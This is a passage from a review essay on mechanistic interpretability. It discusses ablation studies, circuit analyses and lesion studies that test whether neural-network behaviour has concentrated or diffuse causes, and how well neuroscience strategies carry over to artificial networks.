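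Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network is fragile because it uses more of its units, so a random deletion is more likely to hit one that matters. If they are right, networks that generalize well rely on fewer units, and their robustness to deletion does not show that their causes are more diffuse. A network with three important units out of a thousand would survive most random deletions, though its causes are highly concentrated.

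Networks can also tolerate the deletion of units because other units carry copies of the same information. Dropout is a training method that silences a random fraction of units at each step. Networks that memorized their training data under dropout tolerated deletions up to roughly that fraction, then deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this because they expected such a network to make only as many copies as dropout required.

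### A small loss overall, a large loss for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit deletions but also measured accuracy on each class separately. Their networks recognized either ImageNet objects or 365 kinds of scene. The overall results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In the scene network that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, no single deletion reduced overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and deleting selective units reduced it less than deleting other units.

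Accuracy on some single classes fell much more. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so those two losses together reduce it by only 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

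The largest of 365 accuracy losses will be large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. But chance doesn't explain why removing a bed detector lowers accuracy on bedrooms. A unit's selectivity also predicted how much it mattered to the class it affected most. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

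For each class, Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the remaining unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference. The causes of recognizing a particular class, such as waterfalls, are therefore fairly concentrated, even though the causes of overall accuracy look diffuse.

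### Putting a number on diffuseness

Random and ranked removal give different curves, and only the ranked one reliably shows how concentrated the causes are. Suppose two networks each have sixty components whose contributions add up to a margin of 6. In the first, each component contributes 0.1. In the second, one component contributes 3 and the other 59 share the remaining 3 equally.

| | Sixty equal contributors | One with half, 59 sharing the rest |
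|---|---|---|
| Margin lost with the largest removed | 1.7% | 50% |
| Margin lost with the ten largest removed | 16.7% | 57.6% |
| Average loss with ten removed at random | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Effective number of contributors | 60 | 3.9 |

Both networks have the same average random loss because every component is equally likely to be among the ten. They differ only in how much the loss varies. The second network loses 8.5 percent in five out of six draws and 57.6 percent in the one in six that includes the large component.

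The last row summarizes the contributions, c, in one number:

effective number = (Σ|c|)² / Σc²

Economists use the same calculation to measure how concentrated a market is. For sixty contributions of 0.1, it gives 6² / 0.6 = 60. For the unequal network, with the total scaled to 1, it gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.25/59), or about 3.9. If one component supplies half the total, the effective number can't exceed 4, however many components share the rest.

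The absolute values matter when components oppose each other. In the hundred-component network, the absolute contributions sum to 10, but opposing components cancel most of the support and leave a margin of 2. The formula gives 10² / 1 = 100. Without the absolute values it would give 2² / 1 = 4, even though all the components are the same size. Counting only the supporting components gives 60. Researchers should report whether the count includes opposing components and how much of the support they cancel.

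Interactions between components can make the effective number misleading. Self-repair, for example, can make a concentrated cause look diffuse. Suppose one main component contributes 1.0, ten others contribute 0.1 each, and a backup fully replaces the main component if it fails. Removing components one at a time then shows only the ten small effects, so the effective number is 10. If the experimenter holds the backup at its normal activity, the main component's effect also appears, and the effective number falls to 2² / 1.1, or about 3.6.

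Measurement error can also inflate the effective number. Suppose one neuron produces the entire margin of 1.0 and a thousand others do nothing, but error gives each of them an apparent effect of size 0.01. The effective number is then 11² / 1.1 = 110 instead of 1. For a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers have to estimate the error before they can trust a large effective number.

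The effective number of causes also depends on the choice of unit. If sixty neurons with equal effects belong to six heads, ten in each, the effective number is 60 for neurons and 6 for heads. If all sixty affect the output only by moving activity along one direction, the effective number is 1 for directions. Grouping can also hide causes, because equal and opposite effects within a group cancel out.

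### Circuits in language models

Five preprints from 2026 provide evidence about language models, though none reports an effective number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits, the small sets of parts that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. It covers five models of two to four billion parameters across six tasks, including two-digit addition, science exam questions and completing a sentence with the right name.

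For each of a thousand examples per task, the researchers estimated every part's effect and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside MLPs. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both combine the change in a part's activity between two prompts with the output's sensitivity to that activity.

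They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the result for EAP-IG first and RelP second.

| Property | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Necessity: accuracy lost beyond a random set of equal size, as a share of intact accuracy | 0.56, 0.11 | 0.49, 0.50 |
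| Specificity: points lost beyond the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLPs. Each MLP in that model contains 8,192 neurons, so different tasks can share an MLP without sharing many neurons.

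The neuron circuits were specific, but most of the neurons that mattered for one example did not recur across the task. A consistency of 3.9 percent implies that the recurring neurons make up less than 1 percent of the model's MLP neurons. Removing them typically eliminated about half of the model's accuracy, beyond the loss from removing random neurons. This is strong evidence that causation is concentrated relative to the size of the model. But the recurring neurons still number roughly 900 to 2,700, which is a lot for one explanation to cover.

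Some tasks didn't follow the pattern. Removing the heads and MLPs that belonged only to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the name task, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Attention heads are central to this task in GPT-2 small, so a search among MLP neurons may have targeted the wrong kind of unit.

The results also depend on the search method. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation changed the main results very little, so the search method mattered more than the type of ablation.

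### Neurons that matter for one domain

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether neurons specialize in broader kinds of thinking. It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which engage largely separate networks in the human brain.

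For each task, researchers selected the top 0.1 percent of the neurons that supported the right answer, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then tested these neurons on a different task by patching in their activity from a similar problem with a different answer.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
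|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Testing the same neurons in other domains is a useful control because it disturbs the same number of neurons. The losses there were small, so the damage within a domain is unlikely to have come only from the disruption caused by the intervention. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

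Part of the similarity within a domain may come from the format of the questions, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template. Han and colleagues report that similar meaning didn't fully explain the overlap between tasks. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these tasks haven't been tested on the corresponding brain networks.

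Causation can be specialized and still involve many neurons. A thousand neurons could each contribute a little to arithmetic and nothing to social reasoning, which would make the cause specific to arithmetic but diffuse. Han and colleagues selected only neurons with positive effects, so their sets can't show how strongly other neurons counteract them.

### Damage to language models compared with aphasia

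*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compares the writing of damaged language models with transcribed human speech. In five models with about one billion parameters, the researchers set 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They then used another language model to check the output for symptoms of aphasia, an impairment of language after brain damage. The same model checked 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

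| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Both columns include some healthy speakers or undamaged models. The rate of repetition loops is also probably inflated, because the models always chose their top-scoring token, which encourages loops. But the symptoms also combined differently in humans and models. In a smaller set that human experts labeled, 50 of 306 human texts fit a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that these syndromes reflect how the human brain is organized, and that damage to just any language system wouldn't produce them.

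At least one symptom appeared slightly more often after damage to MLPs (59.4 percent of outputs) than after damage to attention (56.8 percent). MLP damage more often made the writing vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the form of words. Damage to early layers had the largest effect, and damage to roughly the last 30 percent of layers had almost none.

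In a model with seven billion parameters, deleting a matrix in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and deleting pairs had little effect. Damaging several layers at once did produce symptoms. When 25 percent of the weights were removed from one type of MLP matrix, 41 percent of outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2 percent after equivalent damage to one type of attention matrix. These results look like diffuse causation, but backups or surplus capacity would also produce them. A count of symptoms could also miss a small change in the margin.

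Another lesion study seems to point the other way. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for weights important across English, Chinese and French. They set the top 1 percent to zero and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Removing the weights most important for a single language did much less damage.

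The two results are compatible. Cui and colleagues lesioned only 1 percent of the weights, but took them from every layer. Roll and colleagues deleted entire matrices but left the other layers intact. The important weights can therefore be a small minority and still be spread over many layers.

The increase in perplexity is also too large to show what the missing weights contributed to normal operation, although they were clearly necessary for it. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse, which means it assigned very low probability to many correct tokens.

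### The same heads on different tasks

A component's contribution can also change when only the instruction changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models which connections exist between points A, B and C. Suppose A connects to B and B connects to C, but A doesn't connect directly to C. The right answer is "true" if the instruction is to check for a path through B, but "false" if it is to check for a direct connection from A to C.

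The researchers chose three attention heads in each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They pushed each head's output up and down by a fixed amount and measured the response later in the network. In the smallest model, changing the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.011 to 0.024, and weakened its influence on the second from −0.015 to nearly zero.

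In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern to the activity in an early layer. The model then read a different fact from the one the instruction asked for, and the same heads responded to different facts. To test whether the heads' interactions had changed too, the researchers measured how one head responded to another before and after the edit. Predicting a new response from measurements in the same condition, instead of from an average across both conditions, reduced error by 53.6 percent in Gemma but only 5.0 percent in Qwen.

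They also report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance, which they measured as the loss of margin under mean ablation. This comparison is weak evidence about the heads because it included a later point in the residual stream, which carries the combined output of everything before it. That point accounted for at least 97.8 percent of the sum of squared importance, so the effective number of contributors was at most about 1.6. Importance appears concentrated because the whole stream was treated as one unit.

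If neurons' roles change with the task, averaging over tasks can make causes look more diffuse than they are on any one task. For example, if ten tasks each depend on a different neuron, the effective number is 1 for each task but 10 when each neuron's effects are averaged across tasks. Measuring only overall accuracy obscured the bed and waterfall detectors in a similar way.

### Deciding a particular case

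A researcher has to specify the behavior, the prompts and the kind of unit before calling a cause concentrated or diffuse. They can then rank the units on some of the prompts and remove them in that order on the rest, recording the margin after each removal. Separate prompts matter because some units rank highly only through measurement error.

If removing a few units sharply reduces the margin, and removing random sets of the same size has little effect, the causes are concentrated. This happened in the factual-verdict task, where one or two core neurons accounted for more than half the margin. If the margin falls gradually and no small set accounts for much of it, the causes are diffuse among those units. If the margin stays flat and then collapses, the units are probably compensating for one another. Their individual effects are then a poor guide to how many of them matter, and removing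 several units together is more informative.

When an effect is spread across many neurons, its cause may still be compact at another level. Mohapatra and Bassett changed which fact the model read by adding one pattern to the residual stream, although that pattern involved thousands of numbers. A list of a thousand contributing neurons may be accurate but a poor explanation if they all matter only because they move the network's activity along one direction.

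## Which strategies carry over from brains to artificial networks

Explaining a network's answer by one direction in its activity space, instead of by a thousand neurons, resembles explaining a monkey's reach by the population vector. Neuroscientists developed this strategy and several others for systems in which single parts seemed to matter little. An interpretability researcher might therefore argue from precedent:

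1. Brains and trained networks both show diffuse causation.
2. Neuroscience has found strategies that explain systems with diffuse causation.
3. Those strategies depend only on features that brains and trained networks share.
4. Therefore, the strategies should also work for trained networks.

In both brains and artificial networks, some behaviors have diffuse causes and others have concentrated ones. Running a maze depends on much of a rat's cortex, whereas judging motion depends heavily on one area, MT. Image classifiers show a similar mixture. The neuroscience precedent is therefore relevant only to behaviors with diffuse causes, and researchers have to establish first that the causes are diffuse.

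### Has neuroscience explained these systems?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites a definition of a mechanism as something that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. By that standard, Goossens and Van Opstal's model of saccades comes close to an explanation.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies in neuroscience and AI interpretability call a finding mechanistic when it shows only that some component has a causal effect. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits speech processing depends on, but they came to better understand the functions of those circuits only after proposing the computational steps that speech processing requires.

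Vilas and colleagues also describe how mapping the brain's connections in the finest detail did not lead to the explanations of cognition that some neuroscientists expected. This was partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one step of an algorithm, and partly because nobody can search that much detail without assumptions about what to look for. Every artificial network comes with the equivalent of such a map in its table of weights, but nobody can explain the network just by reading them.

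The strategies still have some use despite these failures. Lee and colleagues' experiment ruled out simple addition in the superior colliculus, and a double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, though neither is a full explanation. It is therefore safer to claim only that neuroscience has found strategies for eliminating wrong explanations of diffuse systems. Borrowing these strategies may likewise help researchers reject explanations of an artificial network without supplying the right one.

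### What a network allows and what it lacks

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists ways in which that work is easier than neuroscience and urges the field to exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". For example, researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like and set any unit to an exact value. An anesthetic spreads through tissue, and a lesion may cut fibers that only pass through the damaged area, but overwriting an attention head directly changes only that head's output.

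The ability to replay an input matters just as much. Lashley and Wiley would have needed thousands of rats to detect the effect of losing 1 percent of the cortex, because intact rats vary so much. In a network, researchers can measure an ablation's effect on a prompt, however small, by running the prompt once with the ablation and once without it. They still need many prompts to find out whether the effect is general.

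Researchers can replay an artificial network's computation because the network normally produces the same activity each time it receives the same input. This repeatability also removes one of the main reasons to expect a population code. Brains gain accuracy by pooling neurons with independent noise, which averages out across the group, and the artificial network has no such noise to remove.

Training can still favor a diffuse solution for other reasons. Dropout, for example, can make a network tolerant of deletions. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, describes a reason that doesn't involve noise. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step and so favors solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Suppose a network needs a margin of 6, and each component adds an amount equal to its weight. One component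 would need a weight of 6, so the sum of squared weights would be 6² = 36. Sixty components with weights of 0.1 provide the same margin with a sum of 60 × 0.1² = 0.6.

Schiffman derives a general version for small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo 53. Such a network can represent the numbers with 26 kinds of rotation, though one is enough in principle. If the different kinds use nearly separate weights, weight decay favours a solution that uses all of them. In the experiment, the subspace responsible for the task grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions when weight decay continued after the networks had learned the task, and it stayed more compact when Schiffman switched weight decay off. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to destroy performance rose sharply, which means that causation had become more diffuse.

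Brains and networks also acquire their structure differently. Edelman and Gally argued that natural selection inevitably produces degeneracy. Training adjusts the weights of one network to reduce its errors, and doesn't select among varied individuals that must survive. Vilas and colleagues mention proposals to explain intelligent systems partly by how they learn and how that learning evolved, but warn that these proposals are hard to extend to artificial systems. A network may well be degenerate, but Edelman and Gally's argument gives little reason to expect it.

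Suddenly silencing part of a brain or ablating part of a network can push activity outside its normal range. Network researchers can reduce this problem by replacing a component's activity with its activity on another real input, but the combination may still be unnatural because that component's activity comes from a different input than the rest.

### The strategies one by one

Since brains and networks share some of these features and not others, each strategy needs its own assessment.

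| Strategy | What it needs | What a trained network supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Population variable | A rule that combines the units, and a way to change the units while the variable stays fixed | Known weights and exact control over every unit |
| Graded intervention | Control over the strength of the change | Any strength, with a natural range taken from other inputs |
| Multi-site lesion | Many combinations of removals in one system | Thousands of reversible removals, though still a tiny share of the possible combinations |
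| Sudden and lasting removal compared | A system that adjusts after damage | No adjustment while the weights are frozen |
| Sets of solutions | Many systems that perform equally well | Cheap retraining for small networks, few comparable large ones |
| Function relative to context | The same part at work in several tasks | The same prompt with only the instruction changed |

Population variables need a new justification in artificial networks because the argument from noise fails, but researchers can test them far better there than in a brain. Nobody has been able to change the firing rates in a monkey's motor cortex at will while holding the population vector constant. In a network, researchers can keep the activity along one direction unchanged and alter everything else, then do the reverse. Graded interventions are also easier in networks. Ahmad and colleagues set a neuron's signal to half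 its normal strength, which would be very difficult to do precisely with a drug.

Multi-site lesions carry over too, with the limits they already had.

The comparison between sudden and lasting removal doesn't carry over to a frozen network. A songbird's brain adjusts after damage, but a network with fixed weights gives the same result however long after the removal the researcher tests it. Even if further training restored the network's performance after a head was removed, that head might have been important before, because training can change every other component.

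Ordinary training provides something like a natural version of this experiment. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head that continues sequences such as days of the week lost that behavior as a head in another layer began to show more of it. The model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they didn't test how one head takes over from another.

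### Functions that depend on context

A part's role can also change without damage or training. In *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit and Matheson (2022) argue that such changes undermine the usual aim of brain mapping, which is to find the computation each region performs.

Many neuroscientists accept that a brain region contributes to different behaviors but assume that it performs the same computation each time. De Wit and Matheson call this view weak contextualism. For example, one group found that skilled action and speech use strongly overlapping parts of the brain, and proposed that those parts produce complex learned movements, which both abilities require. De Wit and Matheson instead defend strong contextualism, which holds that both the computation and the boundaries of the parts depend on the context.

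The main illustration is a truck's engine. Normally, burning fuel drives the pistons, which drive the wheels. When the driver switches on the engine brake, the wheels drive the pistons, which compress air and slow the truck. Whether a piston powers or slows the truck depends on the ignition and the valve timing, so nobody could tell which it does by examining the piston alone.

De Wit and Matheson also cite experimental evidence. When people watched videos while looking for either vehicles or humans, the tuning of almost every region of the cortex shifted with the target. Another study found that the boundaries of functional areas moved between conditions in the same way each time. These results support context dependence, but they don't show that the computation changed, because a region that follows one fixed rule can respond differently when it receives different input.

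They also argue that even a very abstract description can't give *the* function of a region, because the region might support some behavior that nobody has studied yet. That possibility leaves the description open to refutation, like most general claims in science, but doesn't make it false. Their better objection is that descriptions abstract enough to cover every case, such as "pattern completion", apply to so many regions that they explain little about any of them.

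Part of this dispute can be settled for transformers, because a head's weights are fixed and so always provide a description of the head that doesn't depend on context. That description consists of many thousands of numbers, however, and short descriptions such as "this head moves names" may hold only for certain prompts.

Copy suppression heads, for example, lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, this works against the right answer on the name task because the suppressed word is the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that the same type of head helps in the Pythia models, where both names are strong candidates and the head suppresses the wrong one, which appears more often. The heads perform the same operation in both cases but have opposite effects on the answer, as weak contextualism would predict.

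The claim about boundaries carries over more directly, since whether a cause looks compact depends on how researchers divide the network. De Wit and Matheson recommend starting from a behavior and asking which parts explain it, instead of starting from a part and asking what it does. This suits networks well because researchers can rerun the same prompts under each division.

### What stays the same across training runs

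An explanation of one network may describe an accident of its training. Biologists dealt with a similar problem by studying whole sets of working circuits, and Huang and colleagues did the same with small recurrent networks. Other researchers have looked for stable features in transformers.

Attention heads are not stable enough across training runs to rely on. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a GPT-like design, most of them 50 times, from different random starting weights. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention pattern on the same prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable, and stability was lower in deeper models and on longer prompts. In the deeper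 layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more than others in the same layer, so the heads a researcher identifies as most important may be the least likely to recur in another run.

The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. One would expect this if training constrains the sum more than its parts, because many different sets of contributions can add up to the same total.

A network can also keep the same algorithm while the attention heads that carry it out change. On the name task, one set of heads detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, as a share of its dependence on all the heads that could affect it. These shares were generally above 50 percent and stayed stable throughout training, even as individual heads changed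 roles. The same algorithm largely held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest did not use one type of head. This is evidence of stability over training and across model sizes, but not across repeated runs. It also comes from one family of models on a simple task, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms.

Schiffman compared separately trained networks by looking for subspaces instead of heads. The method records a layer's activity on many inputs and measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activity. It keeps the directions that score highly on the two measures combined, then tests whether the network can do the task with only those directions and whether it fails without them.

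Schiffman first trained three small transformers from different starting weights to predict a random sequence of four symbols. Their trained weights had almost nothing in common, but each network relied on just 3 of its 64 dimensions. These dimensions pointed in nearly perpendicular directions in different networks, yet a linear map could align their activity almost perfectly. The task largely determines this result. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so an accurate network has to distinguish four cases, and four points fit in three dimensions. The networks' axes are also arbitrary, which exaggerates the difference in weights.

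The tests on six pretrained language models are more informative, because nobody designed these models for one task. The models come from four families and range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, Schiffman found one direction that controlled whether the model used a singular or plural verb. The score below is the probability that plural verbs score higher with a plural subject than with a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

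| Change to the activity | Score in the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the agreement direction | 0.91 or higher |
| Remove the agreement direction | 0.25 or lower |
| Reverse the agreement direction | 0.10 or lower |

For "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered one model's probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman tested the direction that the final linear map uses and found that it wasn't both necessary and sufficient. This counts against the possible objection that every transformer has a necessary and sufficient direction at its end, since the margin there depends on one direction of the rescaled residual stream. The agreement directions also gave similar readings on the same sentences in different models, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.94 across families. Some of this similarity would arise in any models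 that choose the correct verb form, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman corrected for whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural. This suggests that the models share more than correct answers.

In the name task, by contrast, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token was enough to produce the right name. Reversing the activity in it reversed the answer, but removing it changed little. Simple addition could explain this without a backup that switches on. Suppose the subspace adds 3 to the margin and the rest of the network adds 1. Keeping only the subspace leaves 3, removing it leaves 1, and reversing it leaves −3 + 1 = −2, so only reversal changes the answer. If the rest of the network added −1 instead, removal would also produce the wrong answer, which fits the below-chance scores for verbs.

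To disable the name task, Schiffman had to remove subspaces at two places, the repeated name and the final token. Together these had 16 to 143 dimensions, compared with 6 to 51 for the smallest pair that could do the task alone. So the cause is small relative to the whole model, but researchers who remove one subspace at a time would miss most of its effect.

### Instability that comes from the method

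An analysis tool can find different features from one run to the next even when the network stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

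Gerasimov and colleagues also report that the unstable features, though individually different, occupied much the same subspace in each autoencoder. But that subspace filled roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognize unstable features by their directions in one autoencoder and did almost as well on another.

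Whether features recur across seeds also depends on the autoencoder's size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of features had a match under a different seed when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 54.5 percent when it had 32,768. A researcher who uses a larger autoencoder to get finer detail may therefore get features that depend more on the seed.

A direction built from many features can be stable even when some of the features change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes finding circuits twice in one language model, each time from a different sample of examples. The two circuits shared 58 to 77 percent of their combined connections, depending on the behavior, but the directions computed from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. An average of many directions changes little when a few drop out, just as the population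 vector hardly moves when it loses a neuron. The stability therefore comes partly from averaging itself, and researchers still have to show that the network uses the average direction.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that EAP-IG, a common method of searching for circuits, can find substantially different circuits when researchers repeat it with the same data. Anyone comparing two training runs should therefore repeat the search on a single network first, or they may mistake variation in the search for a difference between the networks.

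### Borrowing rules of inference instead of tools

Some researchers want to borrow neuroscience's standards of evidence more than its experiments. Vilas and colleagues propose that an explanation of a network should cover four levels, which they illustrate with the recall of facts. The top level is the problem, such as returning "Paris" when given "France" and "capital". The second is an algorithm, which might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, combine the scores and pick the highest-scoring word. The third is the basic operations, such as a memory that detects a pattern and outputs information linked to it. The fourth is the parts of the network that carry out those operations.

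Each level limits what is plausible at the others, so a researcher who finds an important part still has to explain which step it performs. Vilas and colleagues cite a finding that locating a fact in a model's middle MLPs didn't show where to edit that fact. They think a step-by-step account of recall might have prevented the wrong prediction about where to edit. Their framework suits behaviors that have steps but may offer less help when an answer comes from hundreds of small contributions that no short algorithm summarizes.

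Hu and colleagues offer principles for judging individual inferences. Every result depends on how researchers measured it. When researchers choose to explain a behavior by neurons, circuits or directions, that choice is a hypothesis that evidence from other levels can overturn. The network doesn't necessarily use the information that a decoder can find. After showing that a component affects the output, researchers still need to explain what operation it performs, and once they have a list of such operations, they need to explain how those operations depend on one another. Finally, they should check which parts of their explanation still hold when the task, training run or model changes, and reconsider their choice of neurons, circuits or directions if the stable part lies elsewhere.

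Songbirds' recovery from lesions is only a partial parallel to self-repair in language models. Both show that an intervention's effect includes the response of the rest of the system, but they call for different controls. Researchers can wait for a bird's brain to settle after a lesion, whereas in a network they can hold later components at their original activity.

Critics can object that borrowing from neuroscience brings in weak methods along with good advice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the linear probe, a simple decoder trained on a layer's activity, is essentially the same as a technique brain-imaging researchers already used in 2006. It treats the resemblance as a hint that the fields may converge. But the two techniques share a weakness, since neither shows that the system uses the decoded information. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is also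 a reason for caution, because standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal a design that was already known.

Others think networks call for methods of their own. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* recommends starting with what researchers can do to a network but not to a brain. Schiffman's method comes mainly from control theory, where engineers had long known that different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. Schiffman mentions biological degeneracy as a parallel, along with examples from physics and evolution, so the strategy of looking for what all the solutions share could have come from outside neuroscience.

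Vilas and colleagues partly answer both objections with what they call severe tests. Researchers should ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and they can find out by trying the method on a system whose design they know. Such a system is much easier to build from artificial neurons than from living ones. For example, researchers could build one small network with a spare component that switches on and another with a component that always responds in proportion, then check whether a borrowed method can tell them apart. If it can, its record in neuroscience matters much less.
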